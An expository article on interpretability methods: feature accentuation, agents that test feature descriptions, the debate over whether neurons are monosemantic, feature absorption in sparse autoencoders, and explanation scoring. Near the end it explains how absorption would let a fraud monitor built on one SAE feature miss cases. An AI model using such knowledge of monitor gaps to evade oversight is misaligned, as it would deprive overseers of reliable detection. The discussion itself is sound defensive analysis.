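Editing examples by hand is slow, but attribution methods can suggest which part to edit. They estimate how much each region of an image, or each word of a text, contributed to an activation. For images, the result is usually a heatmap. If the heatmap for the dog photograph is bright on the ball and dark elsewhere, "dog" becomes an unlikely description. But "ball" and "yellow disc" both remain possible, because a heatmap only shows where the feature responds, and both descriptions fit that region.

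*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes another problem, caused by the usual way of scaling heatmaps. Suppose two regions contribute 0.8 and 0.4 in one image, and 0.02 and 0.01 in another. If each map is divided by its own maximum, both have values of 1 and 0.5, although the feature hardly responds to the second image. Using one scale for a large set of natural images avoids this. Attribution methods that remove one region at a time also have trouble with features like "dog or ball". When an image contains both objects, removing either one leaves the activation at 9, so neither appears to contribute.

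Accentuation combines a heatmap with an edited image. The program starts from a photograph x₀, where feature visualization starts from noise, and changes it to raise the activation while keeping it close to the original:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \big[\,a(x) - \lambda\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert\,\big]$$

Here h(x) is the list of activations in one of the network's layers, and λ controls how far the image may depart from the photograph. At each step, the program applies the same random crops to both images before comparing them. If λ is too small, the picture changes everywhere, and if it is too large, nothing visible changes. *Feature Accentuation* recommends measuring distance in an early layer, because measuring it in pixels produces faint patterns across the whole image and using a late layer introduces objects that weren't in the photograph.

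In the dog photograph, accentuation might make the ball yellower and leave the dog unchanged, which would suggest a test with a yellow plate. But the program will exaggerate a feature even in an unrelated image. In one demonstration, a photograph of an iguana strongly lowered a network's score for "school bus". Accentuating "school bus" still changed the picture substantially, and a viewer could conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. A photograph that already activates the feature as strongly as possible, on the other hand, will hardly change. *Feature Accentuation* therefore uses a heatmap with a common scale as a mask, so that changes are visible only where the original photograph contributed to the activation.

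Some evidence suggests that networks process accentuated images normally. *Feature Accentuation* used a comparison like the one Geirhos and colleagues applied to images generated from noise. It found that accentuated images of a class were, on average, closer to natural images of that class than the natural images were to one another. The penalty accounts for some of this similarity, because it keeps the accentuated image close to a photograph in one of the layers.

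### Agents that test and revise descriptions

For text, language models can now carry out the whole cycle of testing. In Han and colleagues' system, a language model reads a feature's ten strongest examples and proposes four explanations. It writes a new text to test each one, runs the text through the model under study and records the feature's activation. Depending on the result, it accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or runs another test. Liu and colleagues' system also writes texts that fall just outside the description, which should leave the feature inactive. Its input score is the harmonic mean of the success rates for the two kinds of text. If 90% of the texts that fit a description activate the feature, but only half of the near misses leave it inactive, the description scores 64%.

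The table compares descriptions written in one pass with those that agents tested and revised. The figures for Han and colleagues are averages over 12 layers in three models.

| Study and measure | Features | One pass | After testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues: share of new sentences, written from the description, that activate the feature strongly | 120 | 30% | 59% |
| Han and colleagues: correlation between predicted and actual activations | 120 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
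| Liu and colleagues: input score | 100 | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne: average of three standard scores | 27 | 83.8% | 81.6% |

Han and colleagues used GPT-5 for both kinds of description, so a stronger language model doesn't explain the gain. The gain is much larger for writing new activating sentences than for predicting activations on existing text. This may be partly because the sentence test favours narrow descriptions. A writer who knows that the feature responds to "can't" will succeed nearly every time, even if the feature also responds to something else. The gain for Liu and colleagues may be somewhat inflated, because their agent keeps the best of up to ten rounds, chosen by the same scores it reports.

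*Multi-shot AutoInterp* focuses on features that are hard to interpret and argues that some seem uninterpretable only because readers get a single attempt. It reports that agents improved prediction accuracy by 7.7%. One feature that had seemed opaque turned out to respond to tokens that represent conceptual parallelism.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked above the original 64% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look, because each original was compared with up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The paper's individual cases, such as the French feature, are better evidence that testing helps.

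Agents can also find inputs that the collected examples left out. For one feature, Neuronpedia's 45 examples consisted mostly of the English word "the". Liu and colleagues ran the model's whole vocabulary through the feature one token at a time and found 22 tokens that activated it, none of them in the examples. They included "InThe" and Italian words meaning "in the", such as "nella". The agent's most specific description, Italian prepositional articles, passed every test, even though "InThe" and "inthe" had activations of 40.25 and 29, higher than the 21.75 for the Italian "Nei". The agent missed this because it wrote the positive texts from its own description and looked for exclusions only close to that description. An agent that tests itself this way may never find what its description omits.

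Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had similar tools, including matched pairs in which only the suspected element changes, but it did no better than a single pass. It sometimes found the right description and then replaced it with a worse one. On one feature, it spent 45 attempts rewording its description to gain 2% on the score, without running any more tests. It cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times the $200 per million features that Paulo and colleagues reported for single-pass descriptions. Agents are therefore practical for a few important features but not yet for a whole dictionary.

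*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* finds counterexamples more simply, by using a similarity search to find hard negatives. It then revises the description through a branching series of attempts.

Meng and colleagues train a language model to write a description directly from a feature's direction in the SAE, without reading examples at this stage. In the main test, their largest model agreed with Neuronpedia's description for 52.3% of features. But both the training and the test rely on descriptions that Neuronpedia derived from top examples. A filter removes descriptions that the examples don't support, but if the examples all contained a dog and a ball, "dog" would pass even if the feature responded to the ball.

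### Human and language-model readers

In 2023, people still did this task better than GPT-4. Language models have improved since then, and *FADE* (2025) confirms that stronger ones write better descriptions. It also notes that features in larger SAEs tend to be more specific, so a slightly wrong description that would have activated a feature in a small SAE may fail to activate one in a large SAE.

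Parkhamchuk and Payne compared descriptions of 27 features written by researchers in the field with those from two automated methods. The researchers investigated each feature on Neuronpedia, where they could test their own prompts and change the feature's value. Their descriptions averaged 67.6% on the standard scores, well below both automated methods, and scored best for only one feature.

This doesn't show that people read the examples less accurately, because a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, calculated the scores by applying each description to new text, and it did better with simple descriptions than with qualified ones. The human description of the "so far" feature also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59% on detection, while the narrower description, "so far", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human descriptions better by their own criteria, which include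 covering edge cases and weaker activations. That judgment isn't neutral either, because people wrote the descriptions to meet those criteria.

A language model receives tokens as whole units, so it can easily miss a spelling pattern that a person would see at once. One of the two factually wrong descriptions in the sample of 50 was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". Han and colleagues also note that different language models often describe the same feature differently. Readers can also agree and be wrong, since two readers who see only dogs with tennis balls may both write "dog" even if the feature responds to the ball. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives a similar warning about judging agents by how well they match explanations written by people.

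### When an edited input is unlike real data

A controlled edit shows what caused the activation to change on that input, but the edited input may be unlike anything in the network's training data. If a researcher covers a ball on grass with a grey square, the activation may fall because the ball has gone or because the square has sharp edges. Covering an equally large patch of grass is a useful control. If that lowers the activation just as much, the first edit is weak evidence that the feature responds to the ball.

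Automatic editing is also risky because a program can change a network's response through small patterns that mean nothing to a person. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) compares four programs that edit photographs to change a classifier's answer. They differed in how well they avoided such adversarial edits, and none was the best on all six datasets. The study concerns whole classifiers, but a program that edits an image to change a single feature's response could make the same kind of edit.

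Edited text can also be unlike normal text. Web pages rarely have "wait" scattered through them at random, so a feature's activation on such a page may not show how it behaves on ordinary ones. Ma and colleagues reduced this problem in some of their tests by inserting tokens together with the words that usually precede them. Liu and colleagues' vocabulary test also uses an unusual input, a single token after a start marker, but it can still suggest a hypothesis to test in full sentences.

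Some properties can't be changed separately. A paraphrase that keeps the reasoning must change the words, and changing the words may also change the tone, length or difficulty of the text. If the activation falls, any of these changes could be the reason. Testing several different paraphrases helps, because they are unlikely to share side effects.

A researcher can also look for natural counterexamples, which need no editing, such as real photographs of dogs without balls and balls without dogs, or sentences that nearly match the activating ones. These differ from the originals in many other ways, so they are less precise than edits, but the network processes them as it would any other input. If both methods give the same answer, the result is unlikely to come from the artificial edit or from an unnoticed difference between examples.

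Sometimes the search finds no example that separates the candidate explanations. If every dog in the training data appeared with a tennis ball and every ball with a dog, training did not require the network to distinguish the two, and "dog" and "ball" would predict the feature's activations equally well on all similar data. A photograph edited to remove either one would still produce a definite activation, but it would show how the network happens to respond to a situation that was absent from training. This matters if people will use the feature on unfamiliar images, where a dog may well appear without a ball.

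## Features with several meanings and features with gaps

A researcher could edit the photographs of a dog with a tennis ball to look for the right description among several candidates, but for some features no short description is right. Strictly, "plural nouns" is correct only if the feature activates on every plural noun and on nothing else. Real features depart from this in different ways, and each departure requires a different correction.

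| What the feature responds to | Example | What goes wrong with a short description | Better account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated properties | Korean text and HTTP requests | No short phrase covers both without covering much else | A separate description for each |
| Related properties that grew from one | "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself" | A description of the first misses the later ones | The first property and its extensions |
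| One property that the reader missed | V shapes, described as "cat faces and car fronts" | It lists cases and leaves out what they share | The shared property, tested on new inputs |
| One property with exceptions | Words starting with S, but not "short" | It predicts activations that don't occur | The property, its exceptions and whatever responds to them |

A list of examples that mixes cats and cars could fit any of the first three rows. Exceptions don't appear in such a list because they are inputs that don't activate the feature.

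### The neuron for cat faces and car fronts

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of Inception v1 activates strongly on cats' faces and on the fronts of cars. For years it was the standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings, and the standard explanation was superposition. On this account, a network with too few neurons can use one for both cats and cars because they seldom appear in the same place. Later layers could tell them apart using other neurons, such as one for fur and one for metal. Properties would be grouped almost by accident, so knowing that a neuron detects cats would reveal almost nothing about what else it detects.

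In October 2026, Cammarata rejected this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the neuron detects a V shape that cats' faces and car fronts share. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), the paper that made the neuron famous. The Chinese technology site Leiphone describes the evidence in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026). Foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all activate the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation.

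The two readings predict different activations for some photographs:

| Photograph | If the neuron detects cat faces and car fronts | If it detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Cat with a pointed face | high | high |
| V-shaped spray of water | low | high |
| Cat with a round face | high | low |

The spray of water supports the description "V shape". But a neuron that responded separately to V shapes and to cats would also activate on the spray, and only the round-faced cat would reveal its response to cats. The reported images were also chosen from those that activate the neuron, so they are weak evidence for any description. A fairer test would be to collect photographs that contain V shapes without first checking the neuron's response, then count how many activate it. If most did not, "V shape" would be too broad, even though it covers both cats and cars.

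The negative examples also need care because Inception v1 applies a ReLU to its neurons. The neuron passes zero to the next layer both for a wheel that drives its sum to −5 and for a blank wall that leaves it at −0.1. Round shapes therefore help a researcher work out what the neuron computes, but its output doesn't signal roundness to later layers.

If the V-shape interpretation is right, researchers had misinterpreted the neuron, probably in part because of generated images. Leiphone explains that Inception v1's training data contained many cats and dogs. A program looking for the highest possible activation would add whiskers and fur, and researchers concluded that the neuron represented animals. Cammarata's team adjusted the method so that generated images activate the network along the same path as real photographs.

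*Zoom In* described a second famous case, in which a feature for cars seemed to feed into a set of neurons for dogs. It concluded that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons for a later layer to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, and feed into the circuits for both cars and dogs. This result came from tracing and removing connections, which is better evidence than a list of images.

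### Properties that grow out of one another

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining neurons with several meanings to recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new properties during training that are close to its existing ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

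Almost any two concepts can be linked if enough steps are allowed. If each of 10,000 concepts has 30 close relations, two steps from any concept can reach up to 900 others, and three steps give up to 27,000 paths, more than the number of concepts. A researcher who is free to choose the steps can therefore nearly always find a link. In the "iy" case, though, a record taken during training shows that the neuron detected "diy" before it detected the full phrase. This kind of evidence distinguishes recursive generalization from a link invented afterwards to explain a mixed neuron.

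The difference matters less than it sounds for writing the description. "The letters iy" doesn't cover "do it yourself", so the description has to mention both the letters and the phrase, whether the neuron came to respond to the phrase by growth or by accident. Knowing the history mainly helps with untested inputs. If the neuron grew from "diy", "home improvement" is a sensible input to test next, whereas an arbitrary pairing would give no basis for choosing one.

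Cammarata also tested what happens when neurons are scarce. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in a version with newer architectural improvements and the same model size and training data. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Smaller versions had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger versions had a neuron for each kind.

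Leiphone reports that in the most extreme version, Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one that detected curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at particular angles. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated properties.

This test is less severe than it looks from the numbers. Superposition works only for properties that rarely occur together, and curves and circles are common in photographs, so an early layer is an unlikely place to find it. A layer with 10 neurons may also just have lost most of what the full layer represented. Still, the experiment is evidence against the simple idea that any network short of neurons will combine unrelated things.

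The results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are harder to fit with earlier work. In *David Africa's Shortform*, a reader's summary of the essay, Africa (2026) says that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. But Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script that was not a copy of any neuron. Their model had only one layer, with 512 neurons, and its median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata's claims concern much larger and newer models, so both findings may be correct.

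### How the 90% figure depends on weak activations

A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Based on a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with a few minor extensions. Roughly 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4% are still unexplained.

Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If each pole independently has a 90% chance of having one main role, both poles meet that condition in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may need two descriptions, since their poles can have different roles. A gated neuron can also produce each sign in two ways, which a count of poles doesn't distinguish.

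A larger uncertainty is how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata's example is a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The table uses invented numbers to show how the choice of cutoff affects the results for such a neuron.

| Cutoff, as a share of the maximum | Activations counted | About the Titanic | About other voyages | About technology of the period |
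|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| 20% | 600 | 180 | 270 | 150 |

If "one main job" means that at least four fifths of the activations share a subject, the neuron qualifies at the first two cutoffs but fails at the third, where only 30% of its activations concern the Titanic. The neuron is the same in every row, so the result depends on the cutoff. Cammarata acknowledges this, and says that weaker activations tend to add related subjects more than they make a neuron unreadable. The share also depends on what counts as one subject, for example whether similar idioms in two languages count as one or two.

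Cammarata opposes a standard cutoff for all neurons and thinks each neuron's own range should be trusted. This is reasonable for studying a single neuron but less suitable for an estimate across a whole model, because nobody else can reproduce the 90% without knowing the cutoff used for each neuron. The essay says that a single score isn't important and that the figure was included because early reviewers wanted a rough number. In sets examined more closely, with only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small.

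Like the cutoff, an automated tool that uses only the text before each activation can make a neuron look messier than it is. One such tool marked some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated to the ship, but the next word was often "boat". A later word can't cause an activation in a model that processes text from left to right, but the neuron may be responding to signs that "boat" is coming and helping the model to predict it. Cammarata says that a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs almost always turn out to be related when examined in depth.

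An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The rise from 1.7% to 90% combines a newer model, better tools and a different standard for success, so it doesn't measure how much any one of them improved.

### Grouping activations by circuit

Much of this comes from experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire published in November, with Cammarata as a co-author. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model. This kind of model divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few groups for each token.

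To test how much the weak activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each token to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the original loss was 2.0, it rose by 0.058, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 6% on average. They also report that neurons have most of their effect on the rest of the model when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

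This supports setting weak activations aside, within limits. Converting a 2.9% rise in loss into a share of the neurons' influence requires knowing how far the loss would rise if all of the neurons were set to zero. The weak activations account for little of that influence if the loss would triple, but nearly a third if it would rise by 10%. Some small activations also seem to need separate treatment. Tigges and colleagues examine how reasoning is restored with double-negative activations, the same sign combination in which the "again" neuron was readable but never strong.

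Tigges and colleagues next ask how many jobs a neuron has. They compare what the model computes each time the neuron activates, rather than the texts that activate it. Comparing texts is the usual approach, but whether two texts are about the same thing is partly subjective. For a given activation, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used it, and these neurons form a subcircuit. They then cluster the subcircuits, and each cluster is a mode, or one computational job.

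Tracing of this kind usually uses attribution. One common estimate multiplies an earlier neuron's activation by the rate at which the later neuron changes with it, so an activation of 2 and a rate of 1.5 give a contribution of 3. Arora and colleagues had already built a pipeline that uses such rates, called gradients, to trace circuits through neurons.

Tigges and colleagues' examples include a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. The table uses invented passages, earlier neurons and contributions to show how such modes could emerge.

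| Passage | From a "Denver" neuron | From a "US states" neuron | From a "storms" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| skiing near Aspen | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| the governor in Denver | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| a funnel cloud touched down | 0 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| sirens warned of a twister | 0.1 | 0 | 3.2 |

The first two rows are alike, as are the last two, so a clustering program would find two modes without using the meaning of the passages. Its grouping could also differ from a reader's, because the passages about twisters and those about Denver would belong to one mode if they had the same contributions, however different they looked.

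Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one whose causal effect is much larger than the others'. When a neuron had more than one important mode, there were only a few, and they could be described. They also say that some neurons are polysemantic.

The paper includes random directions as baselines because a small number of modes would mean little if an arbitrary quantity in the network had as few. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that neurons in vision models were no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. The random directions in BERT raised the same concern for text. If a random direction's activations also fell into one or two clear clusters, the clusters would reflect the method or the text. The comparison supports neurons only to the extent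 that they have fewer and clearer modes than the random directions.

### Predicting and driving the neurons

For the third part, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and a judge model worked from the descriptions alone.

In the detection test, the judge predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Random text is easy to exclude, so for a neuron about Colorado, the judge might have done just as well with a description as broad as "the American West". A passage about Utah would be harder to exclude.

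Simulation is a more demanding test, because the judge has to predict the activation at each token. Tigges and colleagues measured how simulated activations affect the model's predictions. Removing a neuron makes those predictions worse, and substituting simulated activations can undo part of the damage. For strong activations, the simulations undid 73% of the recoverable damage. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this was recoverable, the simulation would recover about 0.006. Errors on tokens where the neuron makes no difference hardly affect this measure, which is an advantage over a plain correlation. But it does not test weak activations, where other meanings are most likely to appear.

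The judge could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description names something that drives the neuron, since it would be hard to beat 10 billion tokens by luck, but it can't show that nothing else does. A writer who knew only about the Colorado mode could exceed the corpus maximum with a paragraph full of Colorado place names and never discover that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

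The three results all concern the neuron's strong activations. Tigges and colleagues say that the model depends more on stronger activations and that descriptions are more precise there. The evidence is therefore strongest for the claim that a short description usually captures what a neuron does when it is strongly active. Showing that a description is true of everything that activates the neuron would also require evidence from weak activations.

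### What the critics dispute

MIT Technology Review collected several sceptical responses to Cammarata's essay, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the overall picture.

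Potts's first point was fair to the essay, which describes itself as informal and a working hypothesis. The companion paper has since supplied measurements. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% need not conflict, because they count different things. Two adjacent layers of a thousand neurons each have a million possible connections between them, and accurate descriptions of all two thousand neurons would explain none of those connections. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

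*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), which Anthropic published two months before the essay, still starts from the older view that neurons are polysemantic, with each one contributing to several features depending on context. It also describes a problem that good descriptions wouldn't remove. Features affect one another through a vector with fewer dimensions than there are features, so two features that never occur together can still have a strong connection. A researcher who read that connection from the weights would see a relationship that plays no useful part in the model's behaviour.

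Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the vector that runs through the whole model, but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression far more. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites a method from Goodfire that splits a model's weights into parts and finds fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If this is right, readable neurons and superposition can exist in the same model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also supports this view, finding that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

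The most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), concerns sparsity. It measures how many neurons 23 open models must keep at each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold.

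| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The Qwen model that Goodfire tested looks less sparse when all its active neurons are counted. In each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but they did not prune the shared expert, which is always on. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the neurons were ranked together, 12% would be enough.

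inneratom-ai also found that the neurons in experts look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. Suppose a router sends an expert nothing but text about weather. A neuron there might activate only on storms, and nobody would learn how it responds to stormy marriages. In two models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering program made neurons look almost as selective, so much of the tidiness came from the sorting. The authors haven't run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

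None of this directly tests whether a neuron has a single function. A model could use 286,000 neurons at every token, and each could still have a perfectly accurate description. But using that many limits how well the descriptions can explain a particular output, since no one can read 286,000 of them. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim itself.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. *The Information* reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside replications, which the sparsity study begins to provide.

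### One feature, several descriptions

If a feature has several meanings, the obvious remedy is to describe each one separately. *NeuronScope* does this after sorting the activating texts by meaning, while Tigges and colleagues sort them by circuit. Another approach uses only the neuron's weights, dividing them into directions that each correspond to a set of related words.

These methods can disagree. For the Titanic neuron, sorting by the meaning of the preceding text would separate a passage about the ship from one about a fishing trip. Sorting by circuit might group them together if both lead the model to predict "boat". Both groupings are valid, but the first is more useful for knowing which texts will activate the neuron, and the second for knowing why the model has it.

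Adding descriptions always makes an explanation appear to fit better, even if the new descriptions don't help predict when the feature will activate. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 strong activations, of which 900 concern Colorado, 60 concern tornadoes, and 40 have nothing obvious in common. One description covers 90% of them and two cover 96%. Forty more, one for each remaining activation, would cover the rest but predict nothing about the next activation. An extra description should count only if it predicts activations in text that was not used to write it.

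A rare meaning can still deserve its own description. Suppose someone uses a feature to monitor a model for fraud, and the feature responds to fraud 99% of the time and to legal advice about fraud 1% of the time. The rare meaning could produce most of the false alarms. Tigges and colleagues weigh modes by their causal effect, which is sensible for explaining the model's ordinary behaviour, but someone using the feature for another purpose may have to weigh them differently.

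### How a narrower feature leaves a gap

Sparse autoencoders were meant to replace neurons that have several meanings with features that each have one, but they can produce features that seem to have one meaning and don't activate on some inputs that fit it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Their main example was a feature that activates on words starting with S, with exceptions such as "short". A narrower feature for "short" activates instead, and it also carries the information that the word starts with S.

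The sparsity penalty explains why training produces this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and the word "short" along a direction t, with both vectors of length one and at right angles. The activations are x = s for an ordinary S-word and x = s + t for "short". An SAE with two features could represent this in either of two ways:

| | Separate features | Absorbed feature |
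|---|---|---|
| Direction of the first feature | s | s |
| Direction of the second feature | t | (s + t)/√2 |
| Activations on an ordinary S-word | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Sum of activations on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct x exactly, since √2 × (s + t)/√2 = s + t. But training also penalises the SAE in proportion to the sum of its activations, and on "short" this penalty is about 30% lower for the absorbed version. On other S-words the penalties are equal. Training therefore favours the absorbed version, even though its first feature doesn't activate on "short".

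The encoder has no difficulty in making the hole. It can compute the first activation as

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle s, x\rangle - \langle t, x\rangle\big)$$

which is 1 − 0 = 1 for an ordinary S-word and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". The negative weight on t switches the feature off exactly where the narrower one takes over.

This works because every occurrence of "short" starts with S. If t also appeared without s, the second feature would add s where it was absent, making the reconstruction less accurate. Absorption is therefore a risk wherever one property implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog" and "invoice fraud" implies "fraud". The properties people most want to describe are often implied by narrower ones.

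Feature splitting is related to absorption but milder. When researchers train an SAE with a larger dictionary, a feature for mathematics may split into separate features for algebra and geometry. Each new feature can have an accurate description, and a researcher who wants mathematics in general can combine them. With absorption, the general feature remains and still looks general, so a researcher has no reason to look for the cases it misses.

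To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues needed a way to find the property without relying on the SAE. They trained a linear classifier on the model's own activations to recognise each first letter, and found the SAE features that matched each letter best. They then looked for words on which the classifier was right but all of those features were silent. Such a word counted as absorbed if some other feature had a clearly dominant effect on the model's answer about the letter and pointed partly in the classifier's direction. The absorption rate is

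$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the classifier gets right}}$$

If the classifier recognised 1,000 S-words and 150 met these conditions, the rate would be 15%. The conditions are strict, so the measure will miss words for which several features jointly play this role. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect across hundreds of SAEs for language models, and found that changing the dictionary size or sparsity was not enough to remove it.

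The evidence comes mostly from spelling, where the right answer for every word is known. Properties such as "fraud" or "deception" are harder to check, and their rate may be higher or lower. But the calculation with s and t doesn't depend on spelling, so there is no reason to expect the problem to be limited to spelling.

### What a silent feature shows

Before they knew about absorption, researchers could reasonably treat "short" as a counterexample and narrow the description. They might notice that the feature also doesn't activate on a few other common words and settle on "less common words starting with S". This description would predict the activations better but explain them worse, because the feature doesn't represent anything about word frequency. The gaps depend on which features the SAE learned, so another SAE for the same model may have different ones.

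In the example, the model's activations on "short" contain s at full strength, and so does the SAE's reconstruction. The first feature contributes 0 and the second contributes √2 × 1/√2 = 1, so the total along s is 1, as for any other S-word. The property seems absent only if one looks at the first feature's activation alone.

A feature can also be inactive for other reasons. The model may not represent the property on that input, the SAE may have failed to reconstruct that part of the activations, or the property may be present too weakly to survive the sparsity penalty. A researcher can begin to separate these cases by training a classifier for the property on the model's activations. If the classifier finds the property, the researcher can then look for it in the SAE's reconstruction. If it is there too, some other active feature must be carrying it, and the list of active features on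 that input is usually short enough to check.

A fraud monitor built on one SAE feature would need to be checked for gaps before anyone relied on it. If a narrower feature for invoice fraud had absorbed part of the general fraud feature, the monitor would miss fraudulent invoices. Adding up the contributions of all active features along the fraud direction would close that gap, and so would a classifier trained on the model's own activations. Removing the general feature to stop the model from using information about fraud would also fail, because the narrower feature would still supply it for invoices.

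Neurons have no SAE penalty pushing them towards this arrangement, which is a reason to study them directly. But they may still have gaps. A neuron can also have a negative weight on a narrower property, and a description written from its strongest examples would be just as unlikely to mention it.

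## What a score for an explanation measures

A description that leaves out a second meaning, or a gap like the one at "short", will predict some activations wrongly. A test on new text should reveal both faults, but whether it does depends on which text the researcher chooses and how they score the predictions.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In all three tests, a language model called the scorer receives a description and some text, but not the feature's activations.

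In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons, the scorer rates every token, usually from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between these ratings and the recorded activations, over all tokens in all passages. If a is the activation of token t in passage s, â is the rating, and a bar marks an average over all tokens, the score is:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

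Suppose feature 4117 has activations of 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0 on the words "stir in a cup of sugar", and the scorer's ratings are 0, 0, 0, 9, 0 and 3. The correlation is 0.94 rather than 1 because of the mistaken 3 on "sugar". Doubling every rating would not change the result, because correlation does not depend on scale.

Detection and fuzzing, which Paulo and colleagues added, need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads an unmarked passage and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens have marks around them, and the scorer answers whether the marked tokens fit the description. In active passages the marks are on tokens that activate the feature, and in inactive passages a program chooses where to put them. The usual score for both tests is balanced accuracy:

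$$\text{BA} = \tfrac12\big(\text{share of active examples answered "yes"} + \text{share of inactive examples answered "no"}\big)$$

Balanced accuracy averages the share of active examples and the share of inactive examples that the scorer gets right, so a scorer can't gain by always giving the more common answer. A typical fuzzing run on Neuronpedia has 20 active examples and 5 inactive ones. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0)/2, or 50%.

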